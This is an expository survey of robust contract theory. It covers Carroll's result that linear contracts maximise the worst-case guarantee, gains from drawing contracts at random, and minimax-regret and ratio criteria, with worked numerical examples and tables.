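Carroll proves that letting the agent choose from a menu of contracts gives the principal no higher guarantee than the best single contract. She would still gain from knowing the agent's technology. The worst case for a 20% share is that the agent can produce 80 at no cost to himself, which leaves her 64. If she knew this, she could pay him nothing and keep 80. No single technology limits her to 64 under every contract, which is why drawing the contract at random can raise her guarantee.

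### What each assumption does

**Limited liability** prevents the principal from selling the project to the agent, which in the running example would guarantee her 96.

Requiring the contract to give the agent a minimum expected payoff has less effect. Suppose he will sign only if the known action leaves him at least 21. The principal could add a salary of 5 to the 20% share, which would lower her guarantee to 59, or raise the share to 25% with no salary, which would guarantee her 63. Carroll shows that a linear contract remains optimal under such a requirement, because a larger share satisfies the agent and also improves his incentives.

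The principal can infer the agent's pay from his payoff because costs are non-negative. If he might enjoy an unknown action, his pay for it could be less than his payoff. Carroll therefore adds the largest possible enjoyment to every cost. If that is 5, the known action's cost rises from 4 to 9, so the best share is 30% and the guarantee is (10 − 3)² = 49. Once the possible enjoyment reaches 96, the known action's entire surplus, no contract guarantees her anything.

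A more common complaint is that the model lets the agent produce too much without effort. Few principals would believe that someone who needs 4 units of effort to produce 100 might produce 80 with none. Carroll therefore also considers a principal who knows a lower bound on the effort needed for each level of expected output. If the bound is convex, meaning that each extra unit of output raises it by at least as much as the one before, a linear contract is still optimal.

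A lower bound on costs changes the best share. Suppose every action costs at least 2% of its expected output. At a 16% share, the agent can secure a payoff of 12, and an unknown action leaves him at most 14% of its expected output after costs. He will therefore take it only if its expected output is at least about 85.7, of which the principal keeps 84%, or 72. This is the best guarantee she can get, so even modest knowledge about costs raises her guarantee from 64 to 72 and lowers the share she offers.

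The bound can also depend on how variable output is, since reliable results may be harder to produce than erratic ones. In Carroll's example of such a bound, an optimal contract includes a squared-output term, so it need not be linear.

The range of unknown actions the principal considers possible matters more than the number of actions the agent has. Every guarantee stays the same if she assumes that the agent has at most one action she doesn't know about. But she must consider a wide range of possibilities for that action. If she knew that it closely resembled the known ones, the proof would fail, because the output distribution that makes a nonlinear contract perform badly might not be possible.

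Antić (2021), in *Contracting with Unknown Technologies*, shows that debt can replace a linear contract as the best contract when the principal can rule out the worst distributions of profit. An entrepreneur's project can earn 0, 1/2 or 1, and an investor requires an expected return of 1/48 even in the worst case. If any distribution of profits is possible, the best contract for the entrepreneur gives the investor 25% of the profit. If the investor knows that the probability of zero profit is at most 5/6, the best contract is a debt of 1/8, which the entrepreneur repays whenever the project makes money. Because he keeps all profit beyond the debt, he works harder than he would if he had to share it. When the investor's knowledge falls between these two cases, a mixture of debt and equity can be best.

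When both parties are risk-neutral, they care only about averages, so a straight-line relation between their payments is enough. Carroll reports that if they are risk-averse and the principal knows both utility functions, a similar argument works with utility in place of money. The optimal contract then makes one party's utility a straight-line function of the other's, and pay is generally no longer a constant share of output.

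The argument also depends on how the other side responds to incentives, which is less obvious when the principal hires an organisation. *A General Framework for Robust Contracting Models* (Walton and Carroll, 2022) considers a principal who contracts with a supervisor, who in turn contracts with the agent. Linear contracts are optimal for the principal if the supervisor knows every action available to the agent. They are also optimal if she may know more actions than the principal does, suspects there are still others, and maximises her own worst-case payoff. They are not always optimal if she knows only what the principal knows.

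Walton and Carroll trace the failure to a condition they call responsiveness. Suppose the principal changes the contract to pay the other party more for every output distribution it might have chosen, and less for some distribution it would not have chosen. Responsiveness requires that the other party still not choose the distribution that pays less. An agent who maximises his own payoff always satisfies this condition, but a supervisor guarding against her own worst case may not.

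### When the principal knows only average outputs

A linear contract also has the best worst-case guarantee when the principal knows every action the agent has, with its cost and average output, but not how output varies around that average. Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen proved this in *Simple versus Optimal Contracts*. Dütting and colleagues present the theorem alongside Carroll's in their survey.

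A bonus is risky for such a principal. Suppose the known action yields 100 on average, and she believes it produces at least 100 three-quarters of the time. She offers a bonus of 5.40 whenever it does, so the agent expects 4.05, just enough to cover his cost of 4. If the action actually yields 200 half the time and nothing otherwise, its average is still 100, but he expects only 2.70 and idles. A 4% share of output pays him 4 on average in both cases.

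The general proof is simple when output is a single number. Zuo (2026), in *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts*, considers the case in which every action yields either zero or the maximum possible output, with probabilities that match the action's average output. Any contract then has the same effect as the straight line that joins its pay at those two outputs. The straight-line contract earns the principal the same amount under any distribution of output with the same averages, so the original contract's worst case cannot be better than the straight line's. The principal can then remove any fixed payment, as in the proof for unknown actions.

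Zuo extends the result to an agent who divides his effort among several tasks, each with its own measured outcome. This is harder because there are no longer just two extreme outcomes to join. For each combination of average outcomes, Zuo finds the highest expected pay the agent could get under any distribution with those averages, and then finds the action for which this pay exceeds the agent's cost by the most. Some contract that is linear apart from a fixed payment leads the agent to choose this action for the same expected pay as the original contract does under one possible distribution. The new contract's expected payoff is the same for every distribution with those averages, so its guarantee is at least as good as the original's. Removing the fixed payment and adjusting the rates gives a linear contract with a separate rate for each task.

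Both kinds of ignorance lead the principal to pay the agent a constant share of output, but the shares are very different. In the running example, a principal who knows only average outputs but is sure that the agent can only idle or take the known action should offer 4%, while a principal who thinks the agent may have other actions should offer 20%. Observing that a firm pays a constant share therefore does not reveal which kind of uncertainty it was worried about.

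### Two ways to read the criterion

Taken literally, Carroll's model describes a principal who looks for the contract with the best worst case. This reading yields practical advice. For example, a principal who knows only that the agent can produce 100 at cost 4 should offer him 20% of the output if she wants the highest guaranteed payoff.

Carroll also offers a looser reading, which he thinks may be closer to the truth. People who write contracts often cannot fully describe their problem, let alone solve it, so they may settle for a contract that works reasonably well across many possible situations. In his 2018 survey, he describes the max-min criterion as a way to state this property of linear contracts precisely, even if nobody maximises a worst case. Robustness would not explain why firms so often choose linear contracts if many other kinds did equally well, so it matters that linear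 contracts give the best guarantee.

Economists had long wanted such an explanation. In 1987, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom suggested that linear contracts were popular because they were robust, but doubted that economists could show this effectively with a traditional Bayesian model. Leonid Hurwicz and Leonard Shapiro had already derived a linear contract in 1978 from a worst-case criterion based on ratios.

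The looser reading supports the linear form more strongly than it supports any particular share. In the running example, every share from 15% to 27% guarantees more than 62, so a principal who picks a round number in that range gives up very little. But 4%, the best share if the known actions are the only ones, guarantees nothing. Carroll therefore warns economists not to cite his theorem when they assume that the principal knows all the agent's possible actions and restrict her to linear contracts for convenience. The share they calculate will generally differ from the max-min share.

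The worst-case criterion must also be taken literally when someone inside the model uses it. Walton and Carroll point out that an analyst can treat the principal's worst case as a way of describing contracts, but a supervisor's worst case determines what she offers the agent, and so what he produces. If she does not actually reason from the worst case, the model's prediction of output may be wrong.

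## Drawing the contract at random, and when nature is taken to move

A 20% share guarantees the principal 64, and no other single contract guarantees more. But she could write several contracts and draw one at random. If the agent's technology is fixed before she draws, this raises her guaranteed average payoff from 64 to about 73.

### Raiffa's reply to Ellsberg

The idea goes back to the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, who replied to Ellsberg in the same 1961 journal symposium. It is easiest to see in another of Ellsberg's examples, where one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls and a second holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. Many people don't mind which color they bet on but would rather bet on a draw from the first urn.

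Raiffa advised tossing a fair coin and betting on the unknown urn, choosing red after heads and black after tails. This bet has an even chance of winning whichever color is drawn, so there is no reason to pay extra for the known urn. Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023), in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, strengthen the argument with a known urn that holds 49 white balls and 51 red ones. Betting on white from that urn wins 49% of the time, so it is worse than Raiffa's bet, which wins 50% of the time.

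Zappia (2015), in *Daniel Ellsberg on the Ellsberg Paradox*, reports that most participants in the short debate that followed sided with Raiffa and concluded that people who broke Savage's axioms needed to learn them. But Saito (2014), in *Preferences for Flexibility and Randomization under Uncertainty*, points out that Raiffa calculates the chance of winning separately for each color of ball. You could also calculate it for each side of the coin. After heads you hold a bet on red from the unknown urn, and after tails a bet on black, and in both cases you have no idea how likely you are to win. Saito thinks the second calculation makes more sense if the color of the ball is settled after the toss.

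### The two timings

The same question arises for contracts. Peng and Tang (2024), in *Optimal Robust Contract Design*, assume this order of moves:

1. The principal commits to the probabilities with which she will draw each contract.
2. Nature learns these probabilities and chooses the technology.
3. The principal draws a contract, and the agent sees it and takes his best action.
4. Chance draws the output, and the principal pays the agent.

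Nature moves before the draw here, so its choice can depend on the odds but not on the result. If it moved after the draw, it could choose the worst technology for whichever contract came up, and each contract would earn only its own guarantee. An average of guarantees cannot be higher than the best of them, so the principal could do no better than offering 20% every time, and Carroll's answer would still hold.

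The agent has to see the result of the draw before he acts. If he knew only that his share would be 15% or 20% with equal probability, he would behave as if it were 17.5%, because he cares only about his average pay. A fixed 17.5% share guarantees the principal 63.6, slightly less than a fixed 20% share does.

### A coin toss between two shares

Kambhampati (2022), in *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem*, proved that randomising helps if nature moves first. Whenever the best single contract is linear with a share above zero, a fair coin toss between that share and a slightly smaller one gives a strictly higher guarantee.

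In the running example, the principal could toss a coin to choose between a 15% and a 20% share for the agent. A 15% share alone guarantees her 62.3. Its worst case is an agent who can also produce just over 73.3 at no cost, while for a 20% share that output is just over 80.

| Agent's extra action | Her payoff at 15% | Her payoff at 20% | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 85 | 80 | 82.5 |
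| Just over 73.3 at no cost | 62.3 | 80 | 71.2 |
| Just over 80 at no cost | 68 | 64 | 66 |

No single technology is worst for the principal at both shares. An agent with a 20% share would not take the free action that produces 73.3, because it pays him 14.7 and the known action leaves him 16 after costs. An agent who can produce 80 for free does so at either share, which leaves the principal 64 at 20% and 68 at 15%. Kambhampati's proof shows that when the two shares are this close, no technology gives the principal a lower average payoff than the free 80, so the coin toss guarantees 66. If nature moved after the toss, the guarantee would be only 63.2, the average of the guarantees for the two shares separately.

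The result depends on limited liability. Without it, the principal could guarantee 96 by selling the project to the agent, and no random draw of contracts could guarantee more.

### The best mixture

Kambhampati's coin toss improves on the best single contract, but it isn't the best mixture. His theorem leaves open what the best mixture is and whether its contracts are linear. Kambhampati and colleagues settled both questions in a paper that merges the work of two teams, one of which was Peng and Tang.

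They first prove that replacing every contract in a mixture with a suitable linear one, while keeping the probabilities the same, never lowers the guarantee. The contracts have to be considered together, because nature may add a different action for each contract that could come up, and the agent can use any of these actions under any contract. They show that the links between contracts need not form a loop. Suppose two equally likely contracts do form one, because under each the agent would prefer the action that nature intended for the other. If nature swapped the actions, total output and cost would stay the same on average, but the agent would earn more and the principal less, so the original actions were not the principal's worst case. Without loops, they can apply the argument for a single contract to one contract at a time until all of them are linear.

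The best mixture draws a share between zero and an upper limit a, and the probability that the share is at most α is ln(1 − α)/ln(1 − a). The principal only has to choose a. For the agent who can idle or produce 100 at cost 4, she can work out the guarantee as follows:

1. At the highest share, a, the known action leaves the agent 100a − 4, so he earns at least that much whatever else he can do.
2. At a zero share he earns nothing. Each small increase in his share raises his payoff by that increase times his output. His payoff at share a is therefore the area under a graph of his output against his share, from zero to a. By step 1, this area is at least 100a − 4.
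3. The principal keeps a fraction 1 − α of output. The formula for the mixture makes the probability density at each share equal to 1/(1 − α), divided by −ln(1 − a). When she multiplies what she keeps by this density, the two factors of 1 − α cancel, so her average payoff is the area from step 2 divided by −ln(1 − a).

This gives:

guarantee = (100a − 4)/(−ln(1 − a))

An upper limit of 10% guarantees 56.9, 20% guarantees 71.7 and 40% guarantees 70.5. To find the best limit, set the derivative to zero, which gives:

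−ln(1 − a) = (a − 0.04)/(1 − a)

The solution is a ≈ 0.269. With this condition, the guarantee simplifies to 100(1 − a), or about 73.1, which is 14% more than the 64 from a fixed 20% share.

The average share in this mixture is only about 14%, although 29% of draws are above 20%. About 13% are below 4%, too low for the known action to be worth the agent's while. The principal pays for the higher guarantee when the agent turns out to be ordinary or very capable:

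| Agent's extra action | Fixed 20% share | Best mixture, on average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 80 | 73.1 |
| Just over 80 at no cost | 64 | 73.1 |
| 300 at cost 20 | 240 | 193.7 |

The first two rows are the same for the mixture because the agent's payoff at the highest share is the same in both, and step 3 shows that her average depends only on this payoff.

### Nature's side of the game

To show that no other mixture does better, Kambhampati and colleagues construct a technology under which no contract of any kind earns more than the guarantee. In the running example, its actions range continuously from producing 73.1 at no cost to the known action, which produces 100 at cost 4. If the agent's share is 10%, he produces 81.2 at a cost of about 0.4. If it is 20%, he produces 91.4 at a cost of about 2. In both cases the principal keeps 73.1, as she does at any other share in the mixture.

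The mixture and this technology form a saddle point, meaning that neither the principal nor nature can gain by deviating alone. Offering a menu of contracts therefore doesn't help the principal. Against this technology, the agent still picks one contract from any menu, even a random one, and no contract earns the principal more than 73.1.

It also means that she need not commit to the result of the draw as long as she still believes she faces this technology, since every share that might come up earns her the same against it. But she does need a way to commit if she redoes the worst-case calculation after the draw. If she draws 5%, for example, she will find that it guarantees her only 19 and will want to offer 20% instead. Kuzmics and colleagues describe the same problem with Raiffa's coin, which someone who dislikes ambiguity will want to toss again once it has landed.

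The proportional gain from randomising has no upper limit. It grows as the known action becomes less profitable:

| Cost of producing 100 | Best single contract | Best mixture | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 64 | 73.1 | 1.1 |
| 50 | 8.6 | 18.7 | 2.2 |
| 90 | 0.26 | 2.0 | 7.8 |

The gain is smaller than the ratio suggests, because both guarantees approach zero as the cost approaches 100. At a cost of 90, the principal gains less than 2.

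The agent sometimes gains from the random draw too. In an example from Kambhampati and colleagues, the agent can produce 4 at a cost of 1, or 1.25 at no cost. The best single contract pays him nothing and guarantees the principal the 1.25 he produces at no cost. The best mixture draws his share at random, up to 62%, and raises her guarantee to 1.53 because the share is sometimes large enough for him to choose the more productive action.

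### If the technology cannot react to the draw

An agent's possible actions normally depend on his skills, his tools and the task. Kambhampati and colleagues argue that when the uncertainty is about such physical facts, a lottery held just before the principal presents the contract should not change them. In that case randomising is valuable.

The figure of 73.1 is a lower bound on the principal's average payoff for every possible technology, including the one the agent actually has, so it holds even if no opponent chooses the technology knowing her probabilities. A principal who cares about guaranteed average payoffs and still insists on a fixed 20% share must think that the technology could depend on which contract she draws, which assumes a more hostile nature than her ignorance of the technology justifies.

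The principal should choose the agent before she draws the share. If she draws a share and then advertises the job, a low share may attract different applicants from a high one, which would make the technology depend on the draw.

She might also object that a good average doesn't help her if the draw turns out badly. This objection is weaker for a firm with many agents, because it could assign different shares across them in the same proportions as the mixture and collect close to the average.

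Randomising also brings max-min closer to the Bayesian criterion. Kuzmics and colleagues cite an earlier theorem by Kuzmics about people who can randomise and stick to the result. If such a person never chooses an option that is worse in every state, her choices are always consistent with expected utility under some prior. In the running example, that prior could be certainty that the agent has exactly the technology nature chose at the saddle point. A Bayesian with this belief would be content with any share in the mixture and would not need to draw one at random. The max-min principal, however, gets her "prior" from a worst-case calculation, regardless of the evidence about agents.

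### The case against randomising

Axioms for choice under ambiguity do not force anyone to value a random draw. In Saito's model, a number δ between 0 and 1 measures how far a person believes that randomising removes the effects of uncertainty. She values a random choice at:

δ × (the worst case of the average) + (1 − δ) × (the average of the worst cases)

For the coin toss between 15% and 20%, the two terms are 66 and 63.2, so the principal prefers it to a fixed 20% share if δ is above about 0.29. The value of the best mixture depends more on timing. It is 73.1 if δ is 1 and 48.8 if δ is 0, so the mixture beats the fixed share only if δ is above about 0.63.

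When δ is 0, randomising has no value. Saito shows that this case corresponds to an axiom called strategic rationality, under which a person never gains from adding a set of options to another set that is at least as good. He considers both this axiom and the opposite one, which makes δ equal to 1, strong requirements, and expects most people to fall in between. Ke and Zhang (2020), in *Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion*, reach a similar middle position by dividing nature's move in two. Nature chooses a set of priors before the person acts and one prior from that set afterwards, so randomising may remove only part of the ambiguity.

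This disagreement cannot arise in the usual framework for ambiguity, which Gilboa and Schmeidler also use. Monet and Vergopoulos (2023) explain in *Ambiguity, Randomization and the Timing of Resolution of Uncertainty* that the framework assumes the uncertain state is settled before the outcome of the randomising device. The order makes no difference to someone with a single prior, but fixing it this way excludes some plausible forms of ambiguity aversion.

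In these models, a principal can refuse to randomise without being inconsistent, but her view of the timing may still be wrong. If she knows the agent's abilities were settled before she drew the contract, a δ of zero is hard to defend as a belief about when nature moves.

Experiments commonly pay participants for one randomly selected decision, which can act as a hedge against ambiguity. *Randomize at your own risk* (2022) examined this practice and found that about half of the ambiguity-averse participants treated their decisions as a single problem, while the other half considered each one separately.

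Kuzmics and colleagues tested Raiffa's argument by offering some participants a coin toss that the experimenters would carry out. Before choosing, some participants watched two videos, one explaining the chances for each color of ball and the other the chances for each side of the coin. Of the 56 people who saw both videos and could choose the coin, 55% chose it and 23% bet on white. Among 60 others who saw similar videos but had to imagine their own coin, 58% bet on white. The researchers decided to compare these two groups only after seeing the data, but the difference is large and suggests that many people want the hedge if someone else will make them follow the toss. Beliefs about timing cannot explain the 23% who bet on white, because the experimenters had told them that the toss would come after the balls were drawn.

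## Minimising regret, and securing a fraction of what was attainable

The max-min criterion ignores opportunities that the principal misses. Suppose she offers the agent a 20% share, and he turns out to be able to produce 200 at cost 50. His share would be only 40, which is less than his cost, so he takes the known action instead and she earns 80. This is above her guarantee of 64, so there is no loss by the max-min criterion. But with a 50% share he would have produced 200 and she would have earned 100. If she had known about the action, she could have offered him exactly 50 for an output of 200 and kept 150.

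For each contract, the principal finds the technology under which she falls furthest short of her full-information benchmark. Under the minimax-regret criterion, she chooses the contract whose largest shortfall is smallest.

### The benchmark and the bound on output

The calculations below use the surplus from the agent's best action as the benchmark. An informed principal can't always earn this much, because she still has to motivate the agent. But if each action always yields its average output, she can earn the full surplus under the technologies that are worst here, by paying the agent's cost when she sees the output she wants and nothing otherwise.

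She also needs an upper bound on output. If she offers the agent less than the full output, he might have an action that would produce an enormous surplus but costs him slightly more than his share. If she offers him everything, she loses an enormous output whenever he could have produced it for free. Without a bound, every share has unlimited regret, so the criterion cannot rank them.

Suppose the principal knows that no action yields more than 200.

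### The largest regret from each share

At a 20% share, the technology that maximises the principal's regret adds two actions to the known one. The first is the costless shortcut that limits her guarantee to 64 and pays the agent just over 16. The second is a project that produces 200 at a cost of just over 24. The agent rejects this project because it would leave him slightly less than 16. Its surplus is 176, so her regret is 176 − 64 = 112.

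The same reasoning works for any share α. Let U be the agent's payoff from the known action, or zero if he prefers to idle, and let u be his actual payoff, which is at least U.

1. No action available to him would leave him more than u. An action's surplus is his payoff from it plus the part of output that the principal would keep, so no action has a surplus above u + 200(1 − α).
2. As in the calculation of the guarantee, the principal earns at least (1 − α)/α times his payoff, which is u(1 − α)/α.
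3. Subtracting the second amount from the first, her regret is at most 200(1 − α) − u(1 − 2α)/α.

When α is below ½, this expression is largest when u is as small as possible, so:

largest regret = 200(1 − α) − U(1 − 2α)/α

When α is ½ or more, it is largest when u is as large as possible. The agent can then produce 200 at no cost, and the principal gives him 200α that she did not need to pay:

largest regret = 200α

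| Share | Guarantee | Regret from too little incentive | Regret from overpayment | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4% | 0 | 192 | 8 | 192 |
| 10% | 54 | 132 | 20 | 132 |
| 20% | 64 | 112 | 40 | 112 |
| 30% | 60.7 | 105.3 | 60 | 105.3 |
| 50% | 46 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 60% | 37.3 | 98.7 | 120 | 120 |

The "too little incentive" column assumes the agent has the worst shortcut and the worst ambitious project for that share. The "overpayment" column assumes he can produce 200 for free.

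Among linear contracts, a 50% share minimises the largest regret, which is 100, compared with 112 under the max-min share of 20%. But it also lowers the principal's guarantee from 64 to 46, and her payoff from 80 to 50 if the agent has no other actions.

### How the answer moves with the bound and the benchmark

Replace 200 with a general bound H. For shares from 4% to 50%, the largest regret becomes:

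H − 108 + (200 − H)α + 4/α

If H is 150, the largest regret is minimised at α = √(4/50), or about 28%, where it is about 70. A lower H makes the ambitious project less valuable, so the principal has less reason to pay for a chance at it. If H is 100, no unknown action can produce more than the known one, and minimax regret selects 20%, just as max-min does.

The selected share is 50% for any bound of 184 or more. With a bound of 200, it would still be 50% if the known action cost 10 instead of 4, whereas the max-min share would rise from 20% to about 32%. A principal who thinks the agent might be very productive therefore ends up with a share that does not depend on what she knows about him.

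The share that minimises the largest regret also depends on the benchmark. Suppose the principal's firm only ever pays commissions, so she compares her payoff with that of the best linear contract for the agent's technology. In the worst case for a 20% share, a slightly larger share would have led the agent to take the ambitious project and earned her almost 160, while a tailored contract could have earned her 176. Her regret from too little incentive is therefore 96 instead of 112, and her regret from overpayment is unchanged. The two regrets are equal at a share of about 36%, so this version of the rule selects that share, and the largest regret is about 71.

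So the same criterion gives 50% or 36%, depending on what the principal thinks she would have done with better information. The lower figure seems more sensible for a firm that would have paid a commission anyway.

### Sharing the crop

A principal can also measure her payoff as a fraction of the full-information benchmark. She then chooses the contract that guarantees the largest fraction across all technologies. This guaranteed fraction is the competitive ratio.

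Hurwicz and Shapiro (1977; journal version 1978), in *Incentive Structures Maximizing Residual Gain under Incomplete Information*, used a form of minimax regret to explain why landlords and sharecroppers so often split the crop equally. Their landlord does not know how hard the worker finds it to produce more. The worst-case criterion doesn't help him choose a contract, because the worker's costs might be so high that any contract earns almost nothing. They therefore adapted Savage's regret, using the ratio of what the landlord earns to what he could have earned had he known those costs, instead of the difference.

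Suppose producing y costs the worker ay², where the landlord knows only that a is positive.

1. With a share s, the worker chooses y to maximise sy − ay², so he produces s/(2a).
2. The landlord keeps a fraction 1 − s of this, which is s(1 − s)/(2a).
3. The surplus, y − ay², would be largest at an output of 1/(2a), where it equals 1/(4a).
4. Dividing the landlord's payoff by this surplus gives 2s(1 − s).

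The unknown a cancels out, so a 20% share always earns the landlord 32% of the attainable surplus. A 50% share earns him 50%, the most any share can secure. With that share, the worker gets 25% of the surplus, and the remaining 25% is lost because the worker produces only half the efficient amount.

Hurwicz and Shapiro also show that no nonlinear reward schedule secures as much. Their argument is easiest to follow for a smooth schedule under which every level of output is the best choice for some worker. The worker receives a share r of total output and a share m of the last unit.

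At the output y that the tenant chooses, his marginal reward m equals his marginal cost, 2ay. The landlord keeps y(1 − r), where r is the tenant's average share, and this is a fraction 2m(1 − r) of the attainable surplus. To secure at least half, the landlord needs m(1 − r) to be at least ¼ at every output. If m were below r, m(1 − r) would be less than m(1 − m), which is at most ¼. So m must be at least r, which means that the average share never falls as output rises.

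At very small outputs m and r are equal, so the condition forces both to be ½. At very large outputs r must level off, since the worker cannot receive more than the whole crop. Then m comes close to r, and both must again be close to ½. Since r starts at ½, never falls, and approaches ½ as output grows, it is always ½.

This result depends on the shape of the cost function. If the cost is known to rise with the cube of output, the best linear share is a third. If the landlord knows that a lies above some minimum, or below some maximum, he can find a schedule that does at least as well as an equal split against the workers he hasn't ruled out, and sometimes better. If he allows for costs of almost any shape, the guaranteed fraction is zero for every schedule, so the ratio no longer helps him choose. The 50% share in the running example arises for a different reason, because it balances missed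 projects against overpayment.

### Buying from a seller with unknown costs

*Procurement without Priors* (Bergemann, Heumann and Morris, 2025) extends the idea to a buyer who knows what each quantity is worth but not the seller's constant cost per unit. The buyer values a quantity q at q^σ/σ, where σ is between 0 and 1. With a higher σ, the value of each extra unit falls more slowly as q grows.

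If the buyer pays the seller a share z of this value, she secures the following fraction of the surplus, whatever the unit cost:

(1 − z) × z^(σ/(1 − σ)) / (1 − σ)

The best share is z = σ, and no other payment rule secures a larger fraction. When σ is ½, the buyer pays half the value and secures half the surplus. This is Hurwicz and Shapiro's case in different units, because a constant cost per unit becomes a quadratic cost when output is measured by its value to the buyer. As σ approaches 1, the secured fraction falls towards 1/e, or about 37%.

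Bergemann and colleagues then allow any cost function under which each extra unit costs at least as much as the one before. In the worst case, the seller can make a certain quantity for free and then faces a constant cost per unit. The free units increase the surplus the buyer could have had without changing how much the seller supplies. A constant share is still the best rule, but it secures less. When σ is ½, the best share is about 41% and secures about 41% of the surplus. As σ approaches 1, the secured fraction now falls to zero.

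They prefer the ratio to ordinary regret partly because a procurement agency needs one policy for purchases of very different sizes. A shortfall of 100 is serious on a contract worth 200 but trivial on one worth a million, so a rule that minimises absolute regret is determined mainly by the largest purchases.

In the running example, where output is at most 200, maximising the ratio gives a share close to the max-min share. The max-min share of 20% secures 64/176, or 36.4%, of the attainable surplus, while the best share, about 25%, secures 36.8%. But the principal still needs a bound on output, because if output could be as high as 1,000, the best share would be about 41% and would secure only 8.5%. Bergemann and colleagues don't need a bound because they assume more about how value and cost change with quantity.

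They also describe a framework by Anunrojwong, Balseiro and Besbes that connects these criteria. The principal chooses the contract with the best worst case of:

her payoff − λ × the attainable surplus

Setting λ to 0 gives max-min, and setting it to 1 gives minimax regret. The ratio criterion corresponds to the λ at which the best worst case is zero. In the running example, the selected share is 20% at λ = 0, 25% at the ratio criterion's λ of about 0.37, and 50% at λ = 1.

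The benchmark can also be a contract that the principal would like to use but cannot. In *Calibrated Incentive Contracts* (2013), Sylvain Chassang considers an investor who would like to use a linear contract, under which the manager shares losses as well as gains, but limited liability rules this out. He adjusts the manager's pay over time so that the investor does almost as well as under the linear contract, whatever process generates the returns. *Repeated Contracting with Multiple Non-Myopic Agents* (2024) also compares limited-liability contracts with linear contracts that lack this protection, but it uses regret in the online-learning sense, where the shortfall adds up over many rounds.

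### When only the costs are unknown

*Regret-Minimizing Contracts* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and Marchesi, 2024) studies the case where the principal knows what the agent can do, and with what results, but not what each action costs the agent. It measures uncertainty by δ, the largest difference between two possible costs of the same action, with output scaled between 0 and 1.

The method starts with the contract that would be best if the agent had one particular set of costs. The principal then adds to the agent's pay a small fraction ε of what she would have kept. This costs her at most ε and gives him a reason to care about her payoff.

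If his true costs differ from the ones she planned for, he may choose a different action. But she can misjudge the difference in cost between two actions by at most 2δ, so he will not switch to an action that reduces what she would have kept by more than 2δ/ε. Setting ε to √(2δ) makes the two losses equal. The benchmark also changes with his costs, but a similar argument shows that this adds only a loss of the same order. Her regret is therefore at most a constant times √δ, so cutting δ to a quarter halves this bound.

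In the worst case, neither menus nor random draws of contracts can improve on this rate, although either can reduce regret in particular problems. Linear contracts alone cannot achieve the rate, even though the method uses their main feature.

Bernasconi and colleagues prove that finding the contract with the smallest regret is APX-hard, which means that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best answer in every case. They do find efficient approximations for some cases. They replace the full set of possible costs with a small list that has a member close to each of them, minimise regret over the list, and then add the same kind of share to protect against costs that aren't on the list. This works only if a short enough list exists and they can solve the problem for that list.

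### Hidden projects and spending limits

Sometimes the agent proposes what to do and the principal decides whether to allow it. *Regret-Minimizing Project Choice* (Guo and Shmaya, 2023) models a division that knows which projects are available and can hide the ones it dislikes. Headquarters can evaluate what the division proposes but doesn't know what else was possible. Its regret is the value of its favorite available project minus the expected value of what it approves.

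If the division can propose only one project, under the best rule headquarters always approves a project that is valuable enough to it. It approves a less valuable one with a probability that is lower the more the division would gain. Headquarters therefore sometimes rejects a mildly useful project, but if it always approved such projects, the division would have no reason to propose anything better.

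Headquarters does better if the division can propose several projects. Suppose the division's favorite is worth 10 to the division and 4 to headquarters, and another project is worth 3 to the division and 9 to headquarters. If the division proposes only its favorite and headquarters approves it half the time, the division gets 5 on average and headquarters gets 2. If the division proposes both, headquarters can choose the favorite with probability 2/7 and the other project with probability 5/7. The division still gets 5 on average, but headquarters gets about 7.6. Guo and Shmaya show that two proposals are enough to achieve the smallest possible worst-case regret.

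The capital-budgeting problem of Hu and colleagues has a similar tension between missing a good investment and funding a bad one. The manager likes running a large project even when it loses money. If headquarters cannot pay her to hold back, its best rule is to set a spending limit and let her invest as she likes below it.

Suppose the budget is 100, the best possible project earns a profit of 0.50 per unit invested, and headquarters can lose at most 0.25 per unit on a project that the manager wants for her own reasons. If headquarters limits investment to k, the largest regret from missed investment is 0.50 × (100 − k), and the largest from wasteful investment is 0.25 × k. These are equal at a limit of about 67, where each is about 17. The largest regret would be 25 with no limit and 50 with no investment.

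Payments can reduce regret further if the manager's private benefits are small. Headquarters then pays her less as she invests more, and nothing once she reaches the limit. A manager with a very good project gives up the payment and invests, so headquarters can set a higher limit. If her private benefits might be large, payments don't help, because a manager with a worthless project may want to invest just as much as one with an excellent project.

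### A legal minimum share

*Robust Regulation of Labour Contracts* (Durandard and Ghersengorin, 2025) applies regret to a regulator who decides which contracts a firm may offer its workers. The firm and the worker know the technology, but the regulator knows only an upper bound on expected output. The regulator measures welfare as the firm's profit plus ω times the worker's surplus, where ω is at least 1.

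The best regulation sets a minimum share of output and allows any contract that pays at least this much at every level of output. The minimum is:

(ω − 1)/(2ω − 1)

Two simple technologies show where this number comes from. Let H be the bound on output and ℓ the minimum share.

1. **The firm could have paid more.** The worker can produce H at no cost, and the firm has no other costs. It pays only the minimum and keeps (1 − ℓ)H. An informed regulator would have given this amount to the worker, so the regret is (ω − 1)(1 − ℓ)H.
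2. **The firm does not hire.** The worker can again produce H at no cost, but the firm has a fixed cost slightly above (1 − ℓ)H. Paying the minimum share would cause a loss, so it hires nobody. An informed regulator would have allowed a lower share and given the worker almost all of the surplus of ℓH, so the regret is ωℓH.

A higher minimum reduces the first regret and increases the second. The two regrets are equal at the share in the formula. A regulator who counts a worker's dollar as worth two of the firm's would require at least a third of output. One who weights both equally would set no minimum, and no weight on the worker raises the minimum above a half. The regulator needs the bound H to make regret finite, but its size does not affect the rule because H cancels out.

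Pavan's lecture slides, *Robust Contract Design*, present a related theorem that Guo and Shmaya proved about regulating monopolies. If the regulator cares only about consumers, the best policy is to cap the price at half the most that any consumer might be willing to pay. A lower cap risks driving out a firm with high costs, and a higher one lets a firm with low costs charge too much. If the regulator also values profit, underproduction matters more, and the best policy may include a limited subsidy.

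### Choosing between regret and the guarantee

Minimising regret is appealing when the main danger is missing something valuable. Hu and colleagues quote the investor Charlie Munger, who said that almost all of Berkshire Hathaway's huge errors lay in "not making a purchase". A firm that funds drug research may have the same concern, since one missed discovery can cost it more than many failed projects. If the firm maximises only its guaranteed payoff, it ignores the losses from missed discoveries.

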